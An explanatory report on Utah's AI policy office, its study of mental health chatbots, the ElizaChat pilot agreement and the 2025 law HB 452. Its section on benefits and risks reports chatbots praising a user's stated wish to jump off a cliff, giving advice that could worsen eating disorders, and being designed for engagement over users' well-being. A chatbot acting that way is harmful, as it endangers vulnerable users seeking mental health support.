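# Utah's study of mental health chatbots and the 2025 law that followed

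## The office and why it began with mental health chatbots

In 2024 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a new unit of the state's Department of Commerce, studied how the state should treat chatbots that people turn to for mental health support. These chatbots use generative AI, software that composes its own replies instead of following a script, and their conversations can resemble a session with a therapist. The study led to a state law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, and a 54-page guidance letter for therapists who use AI in their own work, both in the spring of 2025. The law has been in force since May 7, 2025.

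The findings are spread across several documents. The earliest is a slide deck, the *Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024), which the office showed to a legislative committee while still preparing its recommendations. A later deck, the *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), lists what the office had done by then and what it wanted legislators to enact. The guidance letter, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists*, came out in April 2025. A page on the office's website, *Utah Studies AI Before Regulating It*, recounts the study in a few short paragraphs. Both decks are written in short phrases, so much of the reasoning behind them comes from interviews with the office's director, Zach Boyd, a mathematics professor on leave from Brigham Young University.

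### What SB 149 created

A 2024 law, SB 149, created the office. The governor signed it on March 13 (*S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2024), and it took effect on May 1. The office opened publicly on July 8. At the launch, Governor Spencer Cox said that Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, too little time to write rules for a technology that changes by the month (TechBuzz News, 2024). The new office was to do that work between sessions, and SB 149 gave it two tools.

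The office's learning laboratory is a research programme. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the chapter of state law that now governs the office, requires it to periodically set a learning agenda, which lists the areas of AI policy it intends to study. The office may consult agencies, companies, universities and other outside experts, and it then recommends legislation. These recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them. The office must report its findings to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee each year before November 30.

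The other instrument, the regulatory mitigation agreement, does change a company's legal position, but only temporarily. It is a contract that lets one company use an AI product despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The agreement may give the company a cure period (time to fix a violation before the state can impose a penalty), a lower fine, or another term suited to the product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field, most often the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement.

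To qualify, a company must show technical competence, enough money to meet its obligations, a plan for monitoring risks, a suitably limited test, and potential benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks. The agreement must specify who may use the product, what safeguards apply, what the company must tell consumers, and how it will report to the office. The office audits the company regularly and may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the act, as amended in 2026, allows up to two one-year extensions. Every law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies.

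The two tools are meant to support each other. The office told legislators in its briefing that mitigation would give companies certainty and let its staff observe a product in use. Companies would also have a reason to show the state what they were building.

### The gap in the law

Utah requires a licence to practise mental health therapy. SB 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), defines a licence as an authorisation based on a person "meeting personal qualifications established under state law". Software has no such qualifications, and KUER reported in *In its first year of work, Utah’s AI office laid out mental* (2025) that no standards exist for licensing an AI product the way the state licenses a human. SB 149's section on generative AI also bars anyone from providing the services of a regulated occupation through AI without meeting that occupation's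 requirements.

A company whose chatbot did a therapist's work therefore ran a legal risk. Boyd gave an example in a July 2024 Fierce Healthcare article, *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*. He said that diagnosing depression requires a licence in Utah, so a company that released a bot to do it might, or even probably would, be practising without one. The office conceded in its year-end report that it was unclear how companies aiming at such "higher level" interactions could legally operate.

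Chatbots that stopped short of therapy were not covered by the rules that govern therapists, and few other rules applied to them, so their users had little protection. The office later wrote that no rule had required a chatbot to say plainly that it was not a person, or limited what a company could do with what users told the chatbot.

From May 2024, SB 149 required businesses using generative AI in dealings covered by Utah's consumer protection laws to disclose it if the user asked. Anyone providing the services of a regulated occupation, such as therapy, had to disclose it at the outset. The business behind an unlicensed support chatbot therefore did not have to tell a user who never asked. Utah also already had a general chapter of law on consumers' rights over their personal information, which SB 149 amended, but it was not written with therapy-like conversations in mind.

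Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, asked which chatbot activities should require a licence, what should protect the intimate information users type in, and how the state could decide which activities to allow. She called these matters "regulatory gray areas" at the July launch.

### Why the office chose mental health

The office chose its first topic from a list of dozens of AI issues, using four criteria that it described in its briefing. The topic had to be a substantive AI issue, have a local impact in Utah, be the right size for the laboratory's resources, and have a realistic chance of leading to legislative or regulatory action.

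Mental health chatbots met the office's criterion of substance because they raised questions of data privacy, healthcare and the boundaries of licensed practice all at once. On local impact, the office cited a sustained rise in mental health problems in Utah, particularly among the young, made worse by a statewide shortage of care. It judged the subject small enough to "get our arms around". The remaining criterion was a realistic probability of action, for which the office cited "significant stakeholder support", on the ground that many families worry about mental health and things thought to aggravate it, such as social media and isolation. That does not quite match the criterion, because public concern makes a bill easier to pass but does not guarantee its passage.

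The slide on the shortage gives no figures. In Route Fifty's *As AI in mental health evolves, one states wants to regulate it*, Jeremy Kendrick, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, said that waiting lists were growing and that there were not enough providers to see every patient who needed to be seen. He thought brief automated help might be useful to people waiting for an appointment, but doubted that AI would replace the relationship between therapist and patient. The shortage was thus both the argument for allowing chatbots and the reason to worry about them, since people who cannot get an appointment have fewer alternatives to a bad product.

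Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the office also chose chatbots because other medical uses of generative AI, such as software that takes notes during a consultation, were less controversial. Chatbots were already established and in some cases seemed ready to use, but he called them "really unreliable". It also helped that the office was part of the Department of Commerce, which already licensed therapists and so included the regulator whose rules were in question.

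The study was limited in scope from the start. Fierce Healthcare reported that the office wanted to regulate chatbots used in licensed practice, not applications like ChatGPT. However, the briefing's slide on the mental health AI "landscape" lists OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Replika, a companion app, alongside dedicated mental health products such as Headspace.

To gather evidence, the office surveyed licensed professionals, went on a listening tour, and convened panels and focus groups. It heard from small practices, the large hospital systems Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, national companies, startups, academics and patients. In October 2024 it held public feedback sessions at the State Capitol and at Salt Lake Community College. These methods collect people's opinions and experiences but do not test whether a chatbot helps or harms its users.

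### Three models for regulating a chatbot

Before drafting new rules, the office asked whether an existing form of regulation would fit. Its briefing compares licensing ("it's like a human"), medical device regulation ("it's like a machine") and the software industry's risk practices ("it's like software"). The office noted that consumers expect different things from each.

Licensing is based on a person's training. A therapist earns a degree, practises under observation, follows professional rules and stays within the scope of a particular licence. A chatbot licensed this way would need some equivalent of an examination, a period in which a professional watched it work, and a defined list of things it may do. Observation and a defined scope translate to software fairly well, but the degree does not. An examination gives some evidence of a person's general competence, but it may not do the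 same for a program, which can answer textbook questions correctly and still fail a distressed user.

Medical device regulators evaluate the product itself. They sort devices into three levels by the harm they could do, may require clinical trials, set minimum standards for safety and efficacy, and keep monitoring devices after they go on sale. A chatbot's maker would have to prove that it works before it reaches patients. Regulation would also depend heavily on what the maker says the product is for, and a maker that sells a chatbot as a friendly companion makes no medical claim. Trials would also be hard to apply in practice because each one tests a single version of a product, while developers revise their chatbots continually.

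Under the software model, developers routinely revise a chatbot after release, tracking bugs, monitoring performance and making adjustments. They would also test how it behaves with ordinary users and with people who deliberately try to make it misbehave, and whether anyone could corrupt it by tampering with its training data. This model is the easiest to apply but the weakest public safeguard, because the ethics codes that go with it are, in the briefing's words, "self-imposed".

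Boyd at first leaned towards the kind of proof that device regulators ask for. In July 2024 he told Fierce Healthcare that the state was not ready to authorise these tools in a regulated profession "without clinical evidence that they work". By November he had ruled out licensing chatbots, at least for the time being. He said in the Route Fifty article that licensing them faced technical and practical barriers and would interfere with an emerging technology. The office's year-end proposal borrowed from the models without adopting any of them in full. It proposed a safe harbour, a legal protection for developers who meet set conditions, and included human oversight until a product has proved safe, much as for a trainee, and monitoring for bad outcomes, as for a device.

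### The ElizaChat agreement

The office's other instrument, regulatory mitigation, came into use during the same months. ElizaChat, a startup in Lehi, Utah, founded in 2023, was the first company to apply. The company was building an app that schools could offer teenage students for conversations about relationships, managing emotions and setting personal goals. Boyd expected a phased rollout, beginning with a small group in Utah's public schools.

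The company had designed the app to stay clear of a therapist's work, Boyd told KUER, but worried that the bot "might accidentally go outside of the box". It did not ask for permission to provide therapy, and the relief it got was narrow. The agreement gave it 30 days to correct any accidental unlicensed practice, and consumer protection law still applied in full.

In return, the company agreed to share data with the state and follow a safety plan. The state's announcement describes a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults (TechBuzz News, 2024). If a conversation moved into areas reserved for licensed therapists, ElizaChat had to connect the user with one and provide support to limit any harm. The app was to go first to trusted testers, including the office's own staff, and then gradually to more users. The office's page on the pilot, *ElizaChat*, also lists parental consent,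 limits on topics, anonymised data, clear notice that the user is talking to an AI, and regular reports on performance, safety and outcomes. The law firm Polsinelli, in *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*, noted that the contract refers to cybersecurity multiple times.

Sources differ on when the agreement was signed. The state's announcement is dated December 2, 2024, and Pluribus News' *Legislators move to rein in AI therapy* places the agreement itself in December. But the year-end report to legislators, which was due before November 30, already lists it as executed. Fierce Healthcare had reported in July that the parties had not yet reached an agreement. If the office met its deadline, the agreement was signed between July and the end of November, and December 2 is only when the state announced it.

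What happened next is much less clear. The office's page says the pilot should measure how the app interacts with students, how well it spots signs of risk, and how reliably it passes serious cases to a professional. It names no school district, gives no number of users and reports no results. In Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, a 2025 interview, Boyd said that ElizaChat was sharing data and discussing safety and compliance with the office, and that the office had learned from it. That could describe a pilot in schools or only the earlier round with trusted testers.

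The most concrete account of a school pilot comes from Illinois, where the agreement does not apply. The Record North Shore's *AI chat to support District 112 teens in pilot program* reported that a school district in Highland Park planned to start using ElizaChat on May 1, 2025, with pupils aged 13 and 14. About 200 pupils were eligible, and 10 had signed up by a week before the start.

The office has disclosed more about a later agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system handles prescription renewals. About three months into that pilot, it posted a status update on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, saying that it had received two monthly reports and that they substantially complied with the contract. The office said it posted the update because of public attention, so its silence on ElizaChat does not necessarily mean that the ElizaChat pilot failed.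 But outsiders have no way to judge whether the safeguards in that pilot worked.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* names the ElizaChat agreement as one of the influences on HB 452. The governor signed the bill in March 2025, less than four months after the state announced a pilot that was to begin with a handful of testers, so legislators could hardly have had results from a school rollout. They could draw on what the office had learned in negotiating the contract, such as which risks worried the licensing division and which safeguards a developer would accept.

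## What the office found about benefits and risks

The ElizaChat pilot had no published results, so the office relied on what people told its staff and on existing research. Its only numbers came from a survey of licensed professionals in Utah.

### The 2024 survey

The office showed legislators the survey results before October 2024. It had asked the professionals four questions about AI in behavioural health, which covers mental health and addiction.

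| What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| They used AI tools in their practice | 16% |
| They recommended AI tools to clients | 6% |
| Their clients reported using AI tools for mental health | 15% |
| Their clients reported harm from such use | 5% |

The first figure is hard to interpret because "AI tools" could mean note-taking software as well as chatbots. The next two suggest that many clients were finding these tools on their own. Even if every respondent who recommended AI also had clients who used it, another 9% of respondents had clients who used it without their recommendation.

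The office presented the last figure in its year-end report as "~5% of therapists in Utah report client harm from AI", under the heading "Rising Consumer Harm", though a single survey cannot show that harm is rising. The 5% is a share of therapists, so it does not measure the share of chatbot users who are harmed.

The survey figures count therapists rather than clients, so they don't show what share of clients who use AI for their mental health were harmed. Among 100 therapists who answered in the same proportions, 15 would have clients who say they use AI for their mental health, and 5 would have clients who report harm. If those 5 are among the 15, and each of the 15 has one such client, then 5 of the 15 users, or a third, were harmed. If each of the 15 instead has ten such clients, and each of the 5 has one who was harmed, the rate is 5 in 150, or about 3%. The figures fit both cases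 equally well. They also don't show how serious the harm was, since the question covered "any harms".

The office did not state in either deck how many professionals answered, or what share of those it invited. If 100 answered, the 5% would be five people, and sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 2% and 11%. With 1,000 answers, the range would narrow to roughly 4% to 6.5%. A low response rate could also skew the result, because therapists with strong views on AI may be more likely to reply.

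Therapists also know only what their clients tell them. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed first-year applied psychology students, 73 of whom had used chatbots for mental health. Of these, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Half of the 42 were no longer in treatment, and some may have started using chatbots only afterwards, so the result may exaggerate how much clients hold back. But if Utah's clients are even half as likely to keep this from their therapist, the 15% is a considerable undercount. That figure also leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot instead of seeing a therapist.

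### The consultation

The office's *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024), a slide deck dated October 16, describes a consultation that began on July 1. Staff spoke with "hundreds of stakeholders", including the state health department and the organisations that pay for care. They also worked with a group of legislators and took revised proposals back to selected experts. One stated aim was "stakeholder buy-in". The public had less time to influence the result, because TechBuzz News dates the feedback session at the State Capitol to October 9, a week before the office presented its recommendations.

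The deck lists the benefits the office thought chatbots might have. Users might deal with problems sooner, reach a human therapist at the right time and pay less. A chatbot could support someone at risk of suicide or drug use when no therapist was available, or help sort incoming messages at an overwhelmed crisis line. One professional could supervise several chats at once.

The office feared that users would follow bad advice or lose contact with human therapists. The other harms it listed were companies misusing data, violating privacy, and designing for "engagement", which means keeping users on the app as long as possible, as social media companies do. Boyd said the office had already seen inappropriate engagement mechanisms, and companies that claimed to help with mental health but drifted into things that did not help (Cabrera, 2024, *As AI in mental health evolves, Utah wants to regulate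 it*).

The office took its evidence of bad advice from press reports. In one case, a researcher told an app that she wanted to climb a cliff and jump off, and the app praised her for looking after her mental and physical health. In another, the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot after it gave advice that could make eating disorders worse. The office also cited a widow's account of her husband's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. These reports show that chatbots can respond dangerously, but not how often they do. Kendrick, the University of Utah psychiatrist, told Cabrera that the technology "tends to be very confident when it's wrong", which makes errors harder for users to spot. His university had barred outside models such as OpenAI's because it feared that patients' health information would end up in them.

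The office also reviewed the scientific literature on using AI to teach people about mental health, train providers, assess patients and treat them. It reported, "Some AI tools were safe and efficacious. Others were not." The slides do not identify either group. The office concluded that the state should require evidence of safety and efficacy comparable to that for other devices. The three legislative proposals in the same deck do not include this requirement.

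One slide describes a case that the literature could not settle. A person confides in an app, which over time learns enough to help them very effectively. Eventually it reaches a point where a human therapist would probably refer the person to a colleague. The office asked, but did not answer, whether the app should also have to refer the user, whether the user could remove their data, and where they could complain.

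### Who disagreed with whom

Boyd and Nina de Lacy, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, described the consultation in a 2026 commentary in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. In the abstract, they list "stakeholder divergence" among the review's key insights.

De Lacy's institute, the Huntsman Mental Health Institute at the university, summarised the disagreements in *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*. Clinicians tended to stress potential harms and the risks to their profession. People who had lived with mental illness more often spoke of empowerment, easier access and practical benefits. Academics worried about bias and long-term effects. Everyday users were enthusiastic but uneasy about becoming emotionally dependent on the tools.

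The office deliberately sought the views of people with mental illness. Boyd said that professional societies are organised and politically active, while the people they serve are "so easy to leave out of the conversation". The office spoke with adults living independently with mental illness, people in care facilities and parents of affected children. Boyd said they described their own interests very differently from how caregivers did.

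De Lacy treats the disagreement as information about the technology's risks and benefits, which seems right because the groups see different things. A therapist meets people who still need treatment and seldom hears from someone whom a chatbot helped enough to stay away. A user knows whether a conversation was comforting, but may not know whether it delayed care they needed. Nobody had used the newest products long enough to report on the long-term effects that worried academics. All the groups could therefore have described their own experience accurately, and the office would still not have known whether chatbots did more good than harm.

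Both authors contributed to the work they describe. Boyd ran the review, and de Lacy commented on the resulting guidance letter. The office's slides do not break down its "hundreds" of stakeholders by group, so outsiders cannot tell the ratio of patients to clinicians.

### The guidance letter

The guidance letter is the longest document from the study. In its press release, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said the letter was based on findings from "a comprehensive study", but the letter cites neither the survey nor the consultation. It relies on published research, professional codes of ethics and state law.

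Alice Schwarze and Boyd wrote the letter for the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Neither author is a therapist, and Schwarze, then the office's AI research fellow, specialises in mathematical models of social systems. They thank twelve people, the American Psychological Association and the Utah Behavioral Health Board for comments. They disclose that they used two AI systems, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and reviewed or revised all of the output.

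The letter covers a chatbot only when a patient has an ongoing relationship with a licensed therapist who recommended or prescribed it. Schwarze and Boyd exclude chatbots that people find for themselves, which were the office's main concern when it turned to consumer protection.

Schwarze and Boyd first explain why AI systems make mistakes. A developer shows a program many examples of inputs and correct outputs, such as patient records and diagnoses, and the program learns a pattern that connects them. Sometimes the pattern is wrong. If the records include many women aged 20 to 40 with postnatal depression, the program may link the diagnosis to age and sex alone. It could then suggest postnatal depression for a 28-year-old woman who has never been pregnant.

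They describe seven such failure modes. Several arise because some kinds of patient or diagnosis are rare or out of proportion in the training data, so people with unusual conditions are more likely to get a wrong answer. A program may also fail when a therapist uses it for a task it wasn't designed for, or when the input lacks something important. A transcript, for example, leaves out a patient's gestures and tone of voice. Questions with a false premise can also cause errors. If a therapist asks for a summary of a patient's relationship with a sister who does not exist, the program may invent one.

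Generative AI is harder to manage than software that only picks from a fixed set of labels, such as "high", "medium" or "low" risk. A therapist can list the errors such software could make and plan for each, but nobody can do that for open-ended conversation. Schwarze and Boyd compare using generative AI to driving a car, which people learn by practicing with an instructor because they cannot prepare for every accident individually.

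The letter describes many of generative AI's benefits and risks as "two sides of the same coin". A chatbot that adapts to personal data may make a patient feel understood, but it may cause offense if it adapts poorly. Immersive conversation can help, but a patient who becomes too absorbed may neglect real relationships or become anxious when the chatbot is unavailable. A chatbot can be more sensitive to a patient's culture than the therapist is, or much less so, depending on whether its developers planned for that. Schwarze and Boyd do not estimate how often each outcome occurs. They say the balance depends on the product, the patient and how the therapist uses the chatbot.

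They also warn that an evaluation can make a digital mental health tool look more effective than it is if it measures only the people who keep using it. People often stop using these tools after their initial enthusiasm fades. Some conditions reduce motivation, so the patients who might benefit most may also be the most likely to drop out.

### Therapy given by a chatbot

In the letter, Schwarze and Boyd describe "bot-administered talk therapy", in which a chatbot imitates a therapist in a virtual session. This is the closest of the letter's uses to a therapist's own work. They neither endorse it nor advise against it.

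The office sees extra capacity as the main benefit. A patient could have sessions with a chatbot more often than a therapist can offer them, at any hour and in a preferred language, and the therapist could spend appointments on more complex problems. But the chatbot might contradict the therapist, and a patient might come to trust it over both the therapist and their own judgement. It might also go along with a harmful request, such as one from a person with an eating disorder for ways to lose weight quickly. Relying heavily on the chatbot could weaken a patient's sense of independence and damage their relationships with other people.

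This part of the letter is not thorough enough. In the summary, Schwarze and Boyd write that AI may lack the emotional connection central to effective therapy, and call this perhaps the most fundamental risk. But they leave it off their list of risks for talk therapy, where it matters most. One risk they do list still refers to "homework assignments", a phrase also used in the preceding discussion of chatbots for therapy exercises.

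They write that early research gives grounds for "cautious optimism" that these chatbots work, and cite two studies. Neither study tested a generative chatbot giving therapy to patients.

One is a randomised trial, *Effects of a Chatbot-Based Intervention on Stress and Health-Related Parameters*, for which Schillings, Meißner and colleagues (2024) recruited 118 adults with medium to high stress. They excluded anyone who had a diagnosed mental disorder or was in psychotherapy. Half used ELME, a chatbot that follows fixed rules, for two short sessions a day over three weeks, and the other half got no training.

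ELME made no measurable difference to perceived stress, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. Mindfulness improved relative to the control group, by about one point per measurement on a scale from 14 to 56. Reappraisal, the habit of rethinking a situation to change how it feels, also improved relative to the control group. Well-being rose in both groups. Because the control group did no exercises, the trial cannot show whether the gains came from talking to a chatbot or from practising mindfulness. Participants completed 58% of the programme on average.

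The other study, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* (Aggarwal, Tam and colleagues, 2023), reviewed 15 studies of chatbots that encouraged people to exercise, eat better, stop smoking, take their medication or cut down on substance misuse. It excluded studies that focused only on mental health. Several of the 15 reported good results, but only four were randomised trials, and nine compared people before and after using a chatbot, with no control group. The reviewers advised caution and called for stronger trials. Their search ended in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

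Together, the two studies give some reason to think people will follow a chatbot's exercises and may change some habits, but they offer almost no support for using one as a therapist. Schwarze and Boyd's optimism may still be right, but they needed different studies to justify it.

### What the letter asks of therapists

Boyd told KUER that therapists wanted to know where they could experiment and what the state considered unethical. When the letter came out, Mark Steinagel, the head of the licensing division, said that many therapists were already using AI tools (TechBuzz News, 2025). The letter therefore lists many duties for therapists, most of them phrased as things a therapist "should" do.

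In their letter, Schwarze and Boyd ask therapists to get a patient's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session, and before the patient uses a chatbot for anything beyond intake (collecting basic information from a new patient). The therapist should explain the benefits and risks, what data the tool collects and who receives it. Patients may refuse or later withdraw their consent, although the company may keep data it already has. For intake chatbots and AI-written notes, Schwarze and Boyd ask therapists only to disclose the use of AI. A patient can still object, but the therapist may then refer them elsewhere instead of working without the tool.

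Before using a tool that collects identifiable patient information, the therapist or their employer should sign a business associate agreement with the company that provides it. This contract sets out how the company must handle patient data, when it must report a breach and who is liable for one. If the company refuses to sign, the therapist should not use the tool, even if the company claims to be certified under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

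A therapist who recommends a chatbot should also find out which patients it suits, how often it fails and whether the patient has a history of overusing technology. How closely the therapist monitors its use depends on the patient's risk. Regular conversations about the chatbot may be enough for a low-risk patient, but the therapist may need to promptly read a higher-risk patient's entire chat logs. The patient must also agree to the monitoring. Therapists' legal duty to report matters such as child abuse covers whatever they see in these chats, so closer monitoring brings more responsibility.

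The therapist should check whether the chatbot can respond responsibly in an emergency and bring in help. If it cannot, the therapist should either not use it or take precautions, including judging how likely the patient is to turn to the chatbot in a crisis, explaining its limits and telling the patient where to get help. The more closely a chatbot resembles a therapist, the more Schwarze and Boyd expect it to meet a therapist's ethical standards.

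These are sensible precautions, but they require individual therapists to do much of what a regulator does for a medical device. A therapist can read one patient's chats and catch a dangerous reply, but is much less likely to notice that a product serves one group of patients worse than another. Schwarze and Boyd acknowledge that such a pattern may appear only when someone compares large groups. Therapists would have to get that information from developers or outside researchers, and the letter can only advise them to ask for it.

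LaShawn Williams, a clinical social worker who heads the Mormon Mental Health Association, told KUER that she was pleased to see the letter, though it matched what she and other providers already knew. Her clients sometimes ask a chatbot to analyse a text message, and she has them bring the reply to a session to work through their feelings about it. The letter does not cover a chatbot that a client chose without her recommendation, even though she knows about it. People on a waiting list have no therapist to check the chatbot's data practices or read the chats, so any protection for them had to come from rules for the companies.

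## How the recommendations became HB 452

The office had already proposed rules for companies, guidelines for clinicians and a safe harbour for developers in its 2024 year-end report to legislators. HB 452, which Governor Cox signed on March 25, 2025, made some of the proposed consumer protections binding and made others conditions of an optional legal defence. The bill did not include the guidelines for clinicians.

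### The three proposals

To protect consumers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wanted to ban the sale of transcripts, client data and metadata, such as when and for how long someone used an app. It wanted advertising limits like those for human practitioners, to prevent endorsements and conflicts of interest. Companies would have to put clients' well-being ahead of engagement and conspicuously disclose an app's purpose, capabilities and limits.

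The office wanted the state to clarify that clinicians may use AI if they protect patients' data, obtain informed consent, follow existing professional standards and monitor patients' progress. Clinicians would remain responsible for their patients' care.

The safe harbour was for companies whose products were meant to do the work of licensed professionals. The office told legislators that startups offering "general mental health support" were not its primary concern. It wanted the law to make clear that developers of the more ambitious products owe their customers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming them. The safe harbour would protect developers that met the safety conditions from unlicensed practice laws and from "certain negligence claims", which are lawsuits over harm caused by carelessness.

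The enrolled bill, the final text that both chambers approved, adopted these ideas unevenly.

| The office's proposal | Result in HB 452 |
| --- | --- |
| Ban the sale of transcripts, client data and metadata | Binding ban on selling or sharing health information and user input; no mention of metadata |
| Limit advertising | Binding limits |
| Put well-being ahead of engagement | Condition of the optional defence |
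| Disclose abilities, limits and intended use | Condition of the optional defence; the binding disclosure covers only the fact that the chatbot is AI |
| Guidelines for clinicians | Not in the bill; guidance letter in April 2025 |
| State that developers owe a duty of care | Not in the bill |
| Human oversight until the product proves safe | Defence requires therapists' involvement in development and review |
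| Third-party safety audit | Defence requires regular reviews, which may be internal |
| Protection from unlicensed practice laws | Affirmative defence |
| Protection from certain negligence claims | Not in the enrolled bill |

Representative Jefferson Moss, the House majority leader, sponsored the bill. During the session he distinguished software that helps clinicians with notes and treatment plans from a "therapist in your pocket" for consumers, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). HB 452 deals only with the consumer products. CLEAR's *Utah issues guidelines on AI in mental health care* shows that the office's points about consent, privacy and monitoring reappeared in the guidance letter. Using a letter departed little from the recommendations, because the office had asked the state only to "clarify" what clinicians may do.

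A separate 2025 bill, SB 226, did create one binding rule for clinicians. According to *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025), people in licensed occupations must disclose their use of generative AI when an interaction is "high-risk". That covers cases where the AI collects sensitive personal information and gives personalised information that someone could use for a significant decision, including one about mental health. The rule is narrower than SB 149's, which covered every service in a regulated occupation.

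### Rules for every supplier

The Utah Legislature's enrolled text defines a mental health chatbot as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also claim, or a reasonable person must believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. A company therefore cannot avoid the law just by calling its product a companion. It is unclear whether the definition covers general-purpose chatbots, since many people confide in them but their makers do not sell them as therapy.

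The definition excludes software that only delivers scripted material, such as guided meditations, and software that only analyses what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist. The law probably would not cover ELME, the rule-based chatbot from the stress trial.

The law protects anyone who is in Utah when they use the chatbot. It is less clear which company must comply when one business builds a chatbot and another offers it on a website. HB 452 takes its definition of "supplier" from Utah's consumer sales law, which covers anyone who regularly solicits or engages in consumer transactions, "whether or not he deals directly with the consumer". The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2025) suggested that this mainly means the business running the website, but called the last phrase ambiguous.

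A supplier may not sell or share a user's health information or anything the user types or says to the chatbot. The bill makes three exceptions for health information:

- A health care provider may request it with the user's consent.
- The supplier may give it to the user's health plan if the user asks.
- The supplier may share what the chatbot needs to function with a contractor, if both follow federal health privacy rules.

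The contractor exception matters because many chatbots run on another company's model and send that company every message. But all three exceptions cover only health information, while the ban also covers any other user input. Read literally, the bill lets a supplier send a contractor a user's message about panic attacks but not a message about the weather. A court might well avoid that result, and most messages to such a chatbot would arguably relate to the user's mental health.

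The enrolled text of HB 452 restricts selling or sharing personal information and using it for advertising, but does not stop a supplier from training its next model on users' conversations. Utah News Dispatch reported that a company cannot use personal information for anything except its mental health services, but the enrolled text has no such general limit.

A chatbot may advertise a specific product during a conversation only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or promotional agreement. The supplier may not use what a user has told the chatbot to choose which product to advertise or to tailor how the advertisement appears. It also may not use that input to decide whether to show an advertisement, except one for the chatbot itself. A supplier could show every user the same labelled advertisement for a sleep aid, but could not show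 it only to users who mention insomnia. It could, however, use a conversation to decide when to promote its own paid version, which might be when the user is most distressed. The chatbot may still recommend a licensed professional, including a specific one.

The chatbot must disclose that it is AI and not a human before the user can access its features, at the start of an interaction if the user has been away for more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Daily users may therefore see the notice only once, though they are probably the most likely to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

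The Division of Consumer Protection, another part of the Department of Commerce, enforces these rules. It can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation or take the supplier to court. A court can impose the same fine, order the supplier to stop, and make it give up money earned by breaking the law. That money may go to injured consumers. Violating a court or administrative order can cost up to another $5,000 each time. The bill does not define what counts as one violation, so a supplier's total possible fine depends heavily on whether the division counts users, conversations or messages. The chatbot rules themselves do not let users sue, as MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025) points out.

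### The optional defence

Safety policies are optional under HB 452, but a supplier that writes one, files it with the state and follows it can claim an affirmative defence if the state accuses it of breaking the licensing laws. The supplier must prove that it met every requirement of the policy at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the chatbot's foundation models and training data, its compliance with federal health privacy rules, how it collects and shares data, and its continuing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety.

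The policy must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and describe 15 kinds of procedure, including those for identifying foreseeable bad outcomes, letting users report dangerous conversations, and responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. Others cover discrimination, privacy and instructions for safe use. The supplier must also explain how it puts users' mental health and safety ahead of "engagement metrics or profit". The office had wanted to require this of every company, but HB 452 does not require it of a supplier that never files a policy.

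HB 452 also weakened the recommendations for an audit and human oversight. The office had proposed a third-party safety audit, but the policy need only provide for regular, objective reviews that "may include internal or external audits", so a company's own staff can do them. In place of human oversight, the policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, which does not necessarily require anyone to watch live conversations.

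The most demanding procedure requires the supplier to test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses "no greater risk" to a user than a person faces in therapy with a licensed therapist. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told MultiState that this was "one of my favorite provisions I've ever seen in any legislation anywhere". He argued that policymakers often demand perfection from AI, such as self-driving cars that never crash, and that comparing it with human performance is more sensible.

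Barkley is right that a standard of zero harm would rule out human therapists too, but comparing a chatbot's harms with a therapist's is hard. The bill includes no figure for how often therapy harms people, no list of harms to count and no method of comparison. Serious harm may also be too rare for a small trial to detect. Suppose therapy seriously harmed one client in 1,000 and a chatbot seriously harmed two users in 1,000. A trial with 500 chatbot users would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no serious harm.

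A therapist may also be the wrong comparison for someone on a waiting list. If that person would otherwise get no help, a chatbot somewhat riskier than a therapist could still leave them better off. The test measures only risk, so a harmless but useless chatbot could pass it. The policy must separately provide for reviews of efficacy, but HB 452 sets no minimum level of benefit.

The supplier has to file a description of its testing procedures but not the test results. The bill does not require the state to approve the policy or the supplier to publish it. A policy might therefore not be seriously examined until someone complains about the chatbot.

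### What the defence covers

The defence applies only to claims under two subsections of section 58-1-501 of the Utah Code, which cover "unlawful" and "unprofessional" conduct under the state's licensing laws. It does not protect against fines for breaking HB 452's own rules on data, advertising or disclosure. Some summaries do not make this limit clear. The National Law Review describes a defence in an action "alleging a violation" without naming the law violated, so a reader could assume the defence covers the chatbot rules.

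The Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier that sells chat transcripts, even if the supplier has filed an excellent policy. The policy can be a defence if the state also accuses the supplier of unlicensed therapy, but a supplier that sold transcripts could lose that defence, because the policy must ensure compliance with the data rules and the supplier must have followed it in full.

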